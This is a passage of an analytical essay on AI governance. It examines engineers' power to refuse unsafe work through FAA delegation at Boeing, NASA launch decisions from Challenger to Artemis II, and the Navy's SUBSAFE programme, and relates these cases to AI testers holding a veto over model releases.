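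Sharma aims to move control over information and system design from companies to engineers. This goes further than a veto at launch, because licensed engineers could refuse an unsafe design before anyone trained the model. It could also help engineers resist commercial pressure. If every qualified replacement were bound by the same code, an executive could not overcome a refusal by giving the work to someone else.

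The main difficulty is that AI engineering has few settled standards for a licensing board to enforce. The court in the Hyatt case could compare the connections with a building code, and did not need expert testimony about acceptable practice. An AI licensing board would have no comparable code for loss of control, which researchers do not yet have an agreed way to measure. Two competent engineers could read the same test results and disagree about whether to sign. The board would then have to punish one for a reasonable judgement or accept almost any decision.

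Sharma expects the profession to write the missing standards, and licensing might give engineers more reason to do so. But an examination written too early could test the wrong things. Massachusetts had a similar problem, on a smaller scale, with engineers who protect gas pipes from corrosion. The gas companies said that no professional engineering licence existed for this field and that most of its specialists held a certificate from their own association. The department still required a professional engineer to stamp the design of corrosion protection systems, so the person with the legal authority to approve a design may know less about corrosion than the specialist who drew it up. A similar rule at an AI company could give the final signature to a licensed generalist instead of the tester who found the flaw.

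A board could enforce rules about honesty much sooner. Some of the findings against Duncan and Gillum concerned false statements to others, including that they had checked steel that nobody had checked. A board does not need a theory of AI alignment to establish that an engineer reported a test that never took place, or left a failed one out of a safety report. A licence that covered only such conduct would not settle whether a model was safe enough to release, but it would give testers a personal reason to refuse when a manager asked them to sign for work they had not done.

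## Whether employees can refuse their employer's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an American airliner before it can enter service, but the agency leaves much of the checking to designees, private people or companies it authorizes to find that a design or an aircraft meets the rules. Many designees work for the manufacturer whose aircraft they judge, which makes them more like an AI company's testers than like an engineer who stamps a client's bridge. The main difference between designees and those testers is that a designee's authority comes from the government, so the manufacturer cannot remove it by rewriting a company policy.

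### From individual designees to company units

For decades the FAA individually picked its designated engineering representatives, who could be a manufacturer's employees or independent consultants. Each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The system changed in 2005, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after two fatal crashes.

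Under the new system, called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the FAA delegates to a company, which runs a unit of employees who act for the regulator. Boeing received its authorization in 2009 and could then appoint unit members with little FAA involvement. By the time of the crashes, it had about 1,500 unit members. The FAA office that oversaw them had 23 engineers, or one for every 65 members, who also did their own certification work.

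The change was partly meant to reduce the number of individual questions reaching the FAA's experts. Boeing's managers and advisers now passed information between unit members and the agency. A team of international aviation authorities later found that this arrangement kept members from raising concerns freely. One engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that the older designees knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

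### What a signature does

A design goes through four steps before passengers fly on it.

1. The company shows, with tests and calculations, that a part of the aircraft meets a particular rule.
2. A unit member examines the evidence and, if satisfied, signs a finding on the FAA's behalf that the part complies.
3. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate for the whole design.
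4. Each aircraft that leaves the factory needs its own airworthiness certificate, which the unit may also have authority to issue.

The FAA can keep any finding for its own engineers, but it delegates most findings. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

If a unit member refuses to sign, the company does not get the finding. It can then change the design, bring better evidence or take the dispute to the FAA. Ali Bahrami, then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that manufacturers "can produce anything they want" but cannot deliver what the agency has not approved.

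The rules also protect the member who refuses. A member who makes a finding is legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. The company must keep other duties from interfering. The rules appear in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which a panel of outside and industry experts completed in February 2024.

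On paper, then, the unit member has a binding veto over the employer that only the regulator can override. The regulator sometimes does so informally. FAA staff told the panel about instances in which Boeing and FAA managers had reached agreements that overruled a unit member and the agency's own oversight team, neither of whom had been consulted.

The FAA can also remove a designee who approves too much, but it seldom does. In one case, a designee's appointment ended more than three years after the agency first had concerns about their work. A unit member probably has more reason to worry about a company manager, who can act much sooner.

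### What unit members knew about the 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres this tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push it back down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight, until the pilots lost control.

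Some unit members at Boeing knew about parts of this danger years earlier. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". That delay should have cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast airline pilots would react. Several unit members learned of the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it.

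In 2016 MCAS activated repeatedly during a test flight, and the pilot had trouble keeping the aircraft balanced. A unit member asked whether airline pilots could counteract it. Boeing reviewed the question, concluded that there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. A unit member also asked how false sensor readings would affect MCAS, but colleagues largely dismissed the concern, and the FAA did not hear about either question.

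Boeing also played down how new MCAS was. After staff warned that calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, a unit member approved a plan in 2013 to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. Boeing's lawyer later told the committee that the team had only agreed to keep using the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the same record, the name was limited to internal use.

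The FAA's engineers knew much less. In 2013 the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, including safety documents on MCAS that it had at first kept for itself. Boeing redesigned MCAS in March 2016 to give it more power over the aircraft but did not tell the FAA office that oversaw the company, and that office found out after the Lion Air crash. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the redesign but did not pass the information on.

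The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident.

None of these accounts involves a unit member who refused to approve MCAS and was overruled. Members could refuse approval over noncompliance with the rules, but those rules were not written with a system like MCAS in mind. A member who was worried about the software but could not name a broken requirement had little basis for refusing to sign. An AI tester's veto would have the same gap if it covered only the dangers listed in a safety framework.

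The House committee thought FAA experts would probably have spotted the problem if they had known the details. That is plausible, but the test pilots' silence about the redesign is a reason for caution. A direct line from unit members to the FAA would have helped only if whoever received the warning had passed it to someone who understood it.

### Pressure to sign

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure. More than 520 replied, roughly a third of the unit. Of these, 39% said they had experienced what they saw as potential undue pressure, and four in five of that group had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure, which bears more directly on whether a member would refuse.

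Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress that 97% of those surveyed knew how to report undue pressure. The two figures are compatible, since an employee can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had known about the survey but did not regard undue pressure as a significant problem.

The survey does not show how many members signed something they thought was wrong. Some of the pressure they described came from heavy workloads and from doing two jobs at once, and members who felt pressured may have been more likely to reply. But even if nobody else in the unit felt pressured, the respondents who did would still be about 200 people, or 13% of its members.

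In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA opened a formal case over pressure on unit members. The case was unrelated to the crash. The inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had asked for three extensions before replying, and that the FAA had not accepted the reply. The FAA later proposed a fine of about $1.07 million. It alleged that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers who were not in approved positions, and that managers outside the units had pressured members between September 2018 and May 2019.

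### When FAA managers overruled their own engineers

A unit member who resists the company depends on the regulator for support. In three disputes that the House committee examined, FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

The first concerned the lithium batteries on Boeing's 787. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed enclosing them in a steel container in case they caught fire. FAA managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which accepted the batteries without an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two aircraft produced fire and smoke within weeks of each other, and the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container.

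The second was about the cables that move the 737 MAX's rudder. If an engine breaks apart, fragments can cut the controls, as happened in a 1989 DC-10 crash in Iowa that killed 112 people. In 1997 the FAA had warned Boeing that putting new engines on a future 737 would mean reviewing how well the design protected its flight controls. But in 2016 the agency's managers offered Boeing a way to show compliance without changing the design, and at least six specialists refused to agree.

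Their refusal led to a formal review. A panel of engineers and managers concluded in January 2017 that the proposal did not meet the minimum level of safety, and an oversight board agreed. The responsible manager decided that the agency had followed its rules and procedures, and the FAA certified the MAX that March. At least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts, had recommended against accepting the design.

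The third dispute began when Boeing stopped putting copper foil on part of the 787's wings. The foil spreads the current from a lightning strike and helps keep the fuel from igniting. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on February 22, 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later. By then Boeing had already built about 40 sets of wings without the foil. Bahrami said the company had taken a financial risk by building them early. Another FAA official saw it as gaming the system, because scrapping the wings would have cost millions.

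The battery fires were evidence for the view of the engineer who had wanted the container. The other two disputes are harder to judge. Neither MAX crash involved the rudder cables, and a lightning strike that ignites fuel is so rare that years without one prove little. FAA managers also have the right to overrule their staff, and the committee acknowledged that formal disagreements of this kind are uncommon. It criticized the rudder decision mainly because the managers had not given so many experts a persuasive answer.

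These cases are a problem for proposals to give a government agency the veto over AI releases, because a regulator can come under the same commercial pressure as the company's staff. In a survey of the FAA's safety organisation that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the organisation's staff took part, so the share among all certification staff could be quite different.

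### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with unit members' work for the FAA. It also required the FAA to approve new members, whom Boeing had until then chosen largely by itself. A unit member whose manager pushed for a signature could now cite a law as well as a regulation.

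In 2021 Boeing also separated the management of its unit from its design engineers and business divisions, so that people who wanted an approval would not manage the people who could refuse it. In 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson to hear unit members' concerns.

The law also ordered an expert review, published in February 2024. The FAA's panel interviewed more than 250 people and read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. It found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that a company could still punish a member through pay or furlough ranking, the order in which it sends employees home when work is short.

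Some of the reorganisation changed little in practice. Certain engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and continued to report to their old ones. Company supervisors, who influenced members' pay and careers, could also take part in the annual audit of those members' work for the FAA. Some members told the panel that after they raised concerns about interference, their managers began to treat them differently or gave them assignments they had not asked for.

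These accounts come from interviews and do not establish how common retaliation was. The panel asked Boeing for measurements of whether the new protections worked, but the company did not provide any. The panel concluded that Boeing was not actively monitoring them.

The panel made 53 recommendations, most of them to Boeing. One was to consider removing company supervisors from the annual audits. The panel also recommended that the FAA require its managers to consult the oversight team before settling a dispute about the rules. The FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations in an update to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

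A ban on interference is easiest to enforce against a threat or an angry email. A disappointing pay rise is much harder to challenge, because the manager can always give another reason for it. The surest protection is to have someone other than the manager set the pay of employees who can refuse.

### The 2025 fines and Boeing's partial return

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. According to the agency, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressured a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the member had already determined that the aircraft did not comply.

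Most of the other violations concerned manufacturing. The FAA identified hundreds of quality-rule breaches at factories owned by Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems, and alleged that Boeing had sought certification for two aircraft that were not fit to fly. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025) reported that Boeing had 30 days to respond. The company said it was reviewing the penalties and continuing to strengthen its safety culture.

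If the allegation is correct, the unit member did the job as intended and found against the employer's aircraft. It would also mean that someone at Boeing still tried to change the member's mind, even though Congress had banned interference about three years earlier.

The size of the fine may help explain why. The FAA said it had used its full legal authority, but the fine for all the violations together was $3.1 million. The House committee had already called a $12 million settlement from 2015 insignificant for a company that had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the period in question. For a company of that size, late deliveries could easily cost more than such a penalty.

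The same month, the FAA returned some authority to Boeing. From September 29, 2025, the company could issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, in alternating weeks with the FAA. These certificates cover individual aircraft leaving the factory, so the change did not give Boeing more power to approve new designs. The FAA said it had reviewed Boeing's production quality and was confident the change was safe.

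The FAA also wanted, with good reason, to free its inspectors to watch production more closely. Inspectors who spend less time signing certificates have more time to find faults while workers are still building the aircraft. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the NTSB blamed lapses in Boeing's manufacturing and oversight, as well as ineffective inspections and audits by the FAA.

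### The safety record of delegation

Defenders of delegation can point to aviation's safety record, which is one of the best of any industry. The FAA has relied on designees for more than 50 years. In August 2018 it reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in American commercial aviation had fallen by 95% in two decades. After the MAX crashes, the agency's acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that American airlines had flown 90 million flights in ten years with one passenger death.

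There is also a practical argument for delegating certification work. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that certifying the aircraft took 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year. A regulator that did all such work itself would need far more staff, many of whom would know less about the aircraft than its designers. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason.

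The record is strong evidence that flying became very safe under a system that included designees, but much weaker evidence that the designees made it safe. Engines, pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation all improved over the same decades. The United States has no similar country without designees to be compared with, so nobody can separate the designees' contribution from these other improvements.

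Elwell's figure also excludes the two MAX crashes, because it counts only deaths on American airlines and the aircraft belonged to Indonesian and Ethiopian ones. It therefore can't be used to judge whether Boeing's unit approved the MAX correctly.

The figure is also a weak test of company-run units. Boeing's began work in 2009, and most American passengers in the following decade flew on designs the FAA had approved before then, when it still appointed designees individually. The House committee thought the good record had itself become a problem, because it led Boeing and the FAA to assume that an aircraft that met the rules was safe. But the committee investigated only Boeing's unit, and other manufacturers' units may work better. The international review team noticed that the FAA did not seem to delegate the acceptance of certification plans as widely to other manufacturers as it did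 to Boeing.

In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing's unit began approving finished aircraft in alternating weeks, which could allow a fairer test. Boeing's factories build the aircraft in both weeks, so the FAA could compare how many aircraft each group holds back and how many defects airlines later find in the ones it approves. If Boeing's unit held back fewer aircraft and airlines found more defects in the ones it approved, its members would probably be missing faults or giving in to pressure. Similar results in both weeks would be better evidence for delegation than the accident rate, at least for the inspection of finished aircraft.

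## Whether a "no" holds in spaceflight launch decisions

Shortly before a rocket launches, the person in charge asks the person in each responsible position in turn whether they are ready, and each answers "go" or "no-go". One "no-go" in this final poll holds the rocket, and whoever says it does not have to win an argument, which is why Rosenbacke and colleagues offer the poll as an example for AI companies. But NASA settles its largest safety doubts days, weeks or months earlier, in reviews where a "no" has sometimes failed to stop a launch.

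### What the final poll can stop

NASA's written rules are clearest for launches it buys from commercial companies. NASA's *Launch Services Program Pre-Launch Readiness Reviews* (2005, renewed in 2025) sets out four steps.

1. Between 30 and 60 days before launch, managers review known problems with the rocket.
2. About three days before launch, a flight readiness review closes the remaining questions and certifies that final preparations can begin.
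3. No later than the day before, officials sign a Certificate of Flight Readiness. The signers include the launch programme's manager, the spacecraft's mission director, the contractor, and NASA's engineering and safety authorities.
4. About five minutes before launch, the launch manager conducts the final poll.

Everyone in the poll must say "Go" before the last stage of the countdown can start, so a missing answer blocks the launch just as an objection does. Once that stage has started, nobody may waive a mandatory launch constraint. The mission director and the engineering and safety authorities always have a vote, and the launch manager decides which other NASA organisations get one.

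Crewed launches have a similar poll. Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, and NASA's countdown timeline scheduled the launch director to poll the team 17 minutes before liftoff. Newsday reported that the commander, Reid Wiseman, answered for the crew.

Many of the conditions that could lead to a "no-go" at this point are already written down. The launch commit criteria set acceptable limits for the rocket and the ground equipment, and on Artemis I software checked hundreds of measurements against them at once, according to NASASpaceflight's *EGS Integration Console engineers review Artemis I campaign* (2023). An engineer who sees a reading outside its limit can point to a rule that colleagues agreed on without time pressure.

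A mistaken "no-go" also does fairly little harm. SpaceQ reported that Artemis II could have launched on any of the first six days of April, with more opportunities from April 30. A false alarm on the first day might have delayed the launch by one day, or by about a month if the problem took longer to resolve.

The AI tester with the classifier flaw is in this position only if the company has already written down how many dangerous answers it will tolerate. Otherwise people have to argue about how serious the flaw is, and at NASA that argument belongs in a readiness review.

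### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its solid rocket boosters had failed in the cold. A presidential commission, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reconstructed the decision to launch from the testimony of the people who made it.

A formal block on Challenger's launch already existed. In July 1985, after evidence that an O-ring seal had failed on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. He also had the power to waive it, and did so for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Challenger's readiness review, on January 15, 1986, produced several inches of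 paper, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem.

On January 27, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that built the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F. Thiokol's representative at the launch site, Allan McDonald, told them that this should be an engineering decision, not a programme management one. At 8:45 that evening, 34 people from NASA and Thiokol joined a teleconference.

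The engineers argued that cold made the O-rings harder and slower to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared using a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had come on the coldest flight so far, when the O-rings were at 53°F, so Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below that temperature.

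NASA's managers attacked the reasoning. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and when someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and that it might delay the shuttle until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

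At that moment Thiokol had something close to a binding veto. Its managers then asked for five minutes off the call, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of soot from earlier flights. The senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers decided without polling the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

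Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly. That night its staff found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they could not. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that they could not have proved it, because five of the seals did not fail.

The officials who could still have stopped the countdown did not hear about Thiokol's objections. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's manager, decided not to take them to the next level. Around midnight he and Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, and discussed the booster recovery ships and the ice on the launch pad, but not the O-rings. Aldrich, launch director Gene Thomas and two other top officials all testified that they had not known of the objections. Thomas said he would not have launched if he had known, though hindsight may have influenced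 his answer.

The engineers could only advise, as Mowshowitz noted, but Thiokol could have stopped the launch by standing by its initial recommendation against it. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed that recommendation, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly did not ask for a veto. He told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide.

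Ice on the launch pad caused a separate dispute the next morning. Rocco Petrone, who ran the division of Rockwell that built the orbiter, told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought a launch was unsafe. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich did not take this as a "no-go", and the commission agreed that it was ambiguous. General Donald Kutyna, another member of the commission, told Petrone that "maybe" isn't one of the permitted answers in a launch poll. The ice did not cause the accident, but the misunderstanding shows an advantage of a poll that permits only two answers.

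### Vaughan's account of the same decision

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the launch was a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct, disputing the simpler account that managers broke the rules to overrule their engineers. She first studied three decisions that looked like rule violations and found that they followed NASA's rules. For example, the waivers that the commission had treated as reckless were part of a formal procedure, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*.

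Vaughan also argues that engineers and managers came to accept the damaged O-rings together. Both groups carried on "as if nothing was wrong" despite repeated evidence, she writes in a passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*. Each time the shuttle came back, the damage looked more like an ordinary part of flying, a process Vaughan called the normalization of deviance.

Her account makes a veto look less useful in the years before the accident. Boisjoly's own chart that evening included the reasons for continuing to fly under normal conditions, and he told the commission that those reasons had given him some comfort. If he had held a veto in the summer of 1985, he might not have used it.

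The case for a veto is stronger on the night before the launch, because the engineers did object and, as Boisjoly remembered it, nobody in the room had spoken in favor of launching. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. A veto that required convincing data would therefore have failed. To stop the launch, the engineers needed a right to refuse simply because the shuttle had never flown in such cold, and a right that broad would also have stopped some safe launches.

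### Columbia and NASA's technical authority

Seventeen years later, foam from the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing taken while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. On February 1, 2003, Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. Only this authority would be able to waive technical requirements. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch.

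Two of these powers would have filled gaps that the Rogers Commission had found. Under the board's plan, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint on the boosters, and someone outside the booster project would have decided whether O-ring erosion was an anomaly. Aldrich had testified that the project did not classify it as one, so the reports that should have reached his office were never written.

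NASA first placed the new authority under its chief engineer, and later divided it among engineering, safety and medical officials. Their funding and reporting line are separate from those of the projects they check. A project manager can't simply dismiss their objection, because the officials can take the dispute up through the agency as far as the administrator, who makes the final decision and can overrule them.

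### Two "no-go" votes on Discovery

The best-known test of this arrangement came in June 2006, when NASA was preparing the shuttle Discovery for mission STS-121. Kestenbaum (2006) reported for NPR that hundreds of people attended the flight readiness review and about 20 senior officials voted at the end. Two voted "no-go": Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety.

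They were worried about 37 pieces of foam on the fuel tank, called ice-frost ramps, which keep ice from forming on metal brackets. The largest piece NASA had recorded coming off a ramp weighed 0.121 pounds, compared with 1.67 pounds for the piece that doomed Columbia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*. But engineers could not prove that a larger piece would stay on. *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (Bergin, 2006) reported that a safety panel at Marshall expected four pieces to come off during the launch and wanted NASA to rate the risk "probable/catastrophic".

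Scolese and O'Connor wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before launching. The agency had tried, according to Spaceflight Now, but a large chunk of the new design blew off in a wind tunnel, while the old one shed only a little foam under similar conditions. Delaying the launch would therefore have meant waiting for a design that did not yet exist.

Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, decided to launch. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that foam would not stop the shuttle from reaching orbit, and that if foam damaged the heat protection, the astronauts could repair the damage or shelter on the space station until another vehicle picked them up. He accepted a risk to the shuttle, and said that if NASA lost another one he would move to shut the programme down.

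Both dissenters signed the Certificate of Flight Readiness but did not concur in the launch. Harwood (2006) reported in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that they added handwritten notes saying they did not oppose Griffin's decision, because the crew could wait on the station. O'Connor thought others had heard his concerns, and said he was not going to "throw down my badge". But he warned that keeping nine people on the station would put it under real stress.

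Their votes did not stop the launch, so a "no-go" at this review was not an absolute veto. But the votes did move the decision from the shuttle's managers to Griffin, the one person who could answer for the whole agency. In 1986 Reinartz had kept a similar dispute below that level. Griffin also had to give his reasons publicly, under his own name, before the flight. A recorded override would require roughly the same of an AI company's chief executive.

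It is harder to tell whether the arrangement could have stopped Griffin, because the dissenters chose not to press their objection. They would accept a risk of losing the shuttle but not the crew, and they thought Griffin's decision mainly endangered the shuttle. Two officials said "no" openly and kept their posts, but the case doesn't show what would have happened if they had thought the astronauts were likely to die.

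Discovery launched on July 4 and landed safely on July 17, but one safe landing is very weak evidence that Griffin was right. Suppose that before the flight an observer thought the risk of losing the shuttle was equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. The probability of a safe landing was 90% at the higher risk and 99% at the lower. After the landing, the observer should still put the chance that the risk was 1 in 10 at about 48%, down from 50%.

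The landing also didn't test Griffin's main argument, since the crew never needed to shelter on the station. Measurements of how much foam came off the ramps over several flights would be better evidence of who had judged the danger correctly. Mulloy had made the mistake of relying on outcomes when he defended the O-rings by citing 24 earlier flights, all of which had survived a fault that later destroyed a shuttle.

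### Bringing Starliner home empty

In June 2024 NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams flew to the space station on the first crewed test of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Five thrusters shut down as they approached, and the capsule briefly could not fully control its movement. Controllers recovered four of the five thrusters, and the capsule docked. NASA then had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in it.

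Tests over the summer showed that heat made a Teflon part in Starliner's thrusters swell and block the flow of propellant. But engineers could not predict how much use the thrusters could take on the return flight before failing. On August 24 NASA decided to return the spacecraft without its crew. The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* describes officials who were anxious not to repeat Challenger and Columbia. Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, spoke of "combating organizational silence" and accepted that this could slow the agency down.

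NASA treated doubt about the thrusters as a reason not to carry the crew, whereas Thiokol had treated doubt about the O-rings as a reason to launch. NASA could also bring the astronauts home with SpaceX, while Thiokol's engineers had no alternative to offer. Choosing SpaceX extended a mission planned for 8 to 14 days to more than nine months, and two other astronauts lost their seats on the SpaceX flight.

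Officials said at the time that the decision was unanimous. Steve Stich, the commercial crew programme manager, conceded that there had been tension but said it was not "a yelling screaming kind of meeting".

NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, described a more contentious process. One worker told the investigators that "There was yelling in meetings", according to Wattles in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. According to the findings reproduced by SpaceQ (2026), overlapping roles made it unclear who had authority to decide, and people saw the leaders of the programme and of Boeing's team as too tolerant of risk and dismissive of dissent. The leaders might dispute these perceptions, but the unanimous vote at the end of August doesn't rule out that dissent was unpleasant during the summer.

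The investigators also found that NASA had a motive for leaning towards Boeing, because it wanted two companies able to carry astronauts. NASA acknowledged that this aim had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the flight. "Programmatic advocacy exceeded reasonable bounds," NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said in remarks quoted in SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). NASA had also let the programme investigate itself at first.

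Isaacman thought Starliner should not have carried a crew. Its thrusters had had problems on earlier uncrewed flights, and reviewers had often stopped before they found the cause. The propulsion system also lacked the backup that NASA required for leaving orbit. This flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until shortly before the crewed launch. So NASA made the cautious choice in August only after failing to do so in June, when stopping would have further delayed a programme that was already years late.

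Starliner landed safely in New Mexico on September 7, 2024. One thruster on the crew capsule failed on the way down, which left no spare. NASA officials said the astronauts would have survived the trip, but Stich still thought leaving them on the station had been right. NASASpaceflight (2026) took the same view. The safe landing doesn't prove that NASA raised a false alarm, just as Discovery's safe landing doesn't prove that Scolese and O'Connor did.

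### The heat shield on Artemis II

The Orion capsule from the uncrewed Artemis I mission returned from the Moon in 2022 with pieces missing from its heat shield. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield already fitted to the next capsule and to bring its crew home on a different path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield specialist, publicly opposed flying with that shield, but he no longer worked for NASA and had no vote.

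After the Starliner report, reporters asked whether the same failings might affect Artemis II. According to Wattles, Isaacman said the failings did not extend to the people judging the mission's safety, and that he had sent "second and third and fourth sets of eyes" to check it. Extra reviewers can find what the first ones missed, but an administrator who chooses them can also decide whether to follow their advice.

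Artemis II launched on April 1, 2026, after everyone in the launch poll had answered "go". The poll came too late to be a good place to raise doubts about the heat shield. The launch team had limits for the readings on its screens, but no reading could show how the shield would behave during reentry ten days later, and NASA had decided more than a year earlier to keep the existing heat shield. An engineer with doubts needed a vote in December 2024, when changing the shield was still a real option.

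## What measured results show about the power to stop work

To find out whether a power to stop work makes failures rarer, researchers need counts of failures over many years or many decisions, some with the power and some without. The US Navy has such counts for submarines, hospitals for infections, and banks for bad loans. But the power to stop work usually came at the same time as training, better equipment and new rules, any of which could have produced the improvement.

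### Submarines after the loss of Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive in the Atlantic, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy never established the exact cause. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the most likely account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. In that account, at least one pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. Ice then blocked the air system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

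The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 joints of the suspect kind. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method and found 14% below standard, which suggests that more than 400 were bad overall. But the yard ran these tests on a "not-to-delay vessel basis", meaning they were not allowed to delay the schedule.

Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a certification programme that covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let the vessel recover from flooding.

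1. Workers record each job, such as a weld or a pressure test, and sign to certify that they followed the requirements.
2. Independent reviewers check the records, and auditors inspect a sample of the installed equipment.
3. The programme manager, who is also responsible for cost and schedule, presents the evidence to a senior certifying official. The technical authority, which sets the engineering standards, and a separate safety office must both attend and agree.
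4. After sea trials, the Navy holds a second review before it allows unrestricted operations.

Any participant in the Navy's submarine certification has a binding veto and can stop the process until the Navy has resolved the problem they identified. Duryea, in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture*, describes the arrangement as a "separation of powers". A missing record also blocks certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". If inspectors run out of time, the submarine is delayed. The technical authority can approve exceptions to its own standards, much as the Columbia investigators later wanted NASA's technical authority to do.

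The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which it had never certified under SUBSAFE. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, reports that no certified submarine has been lost at sea.

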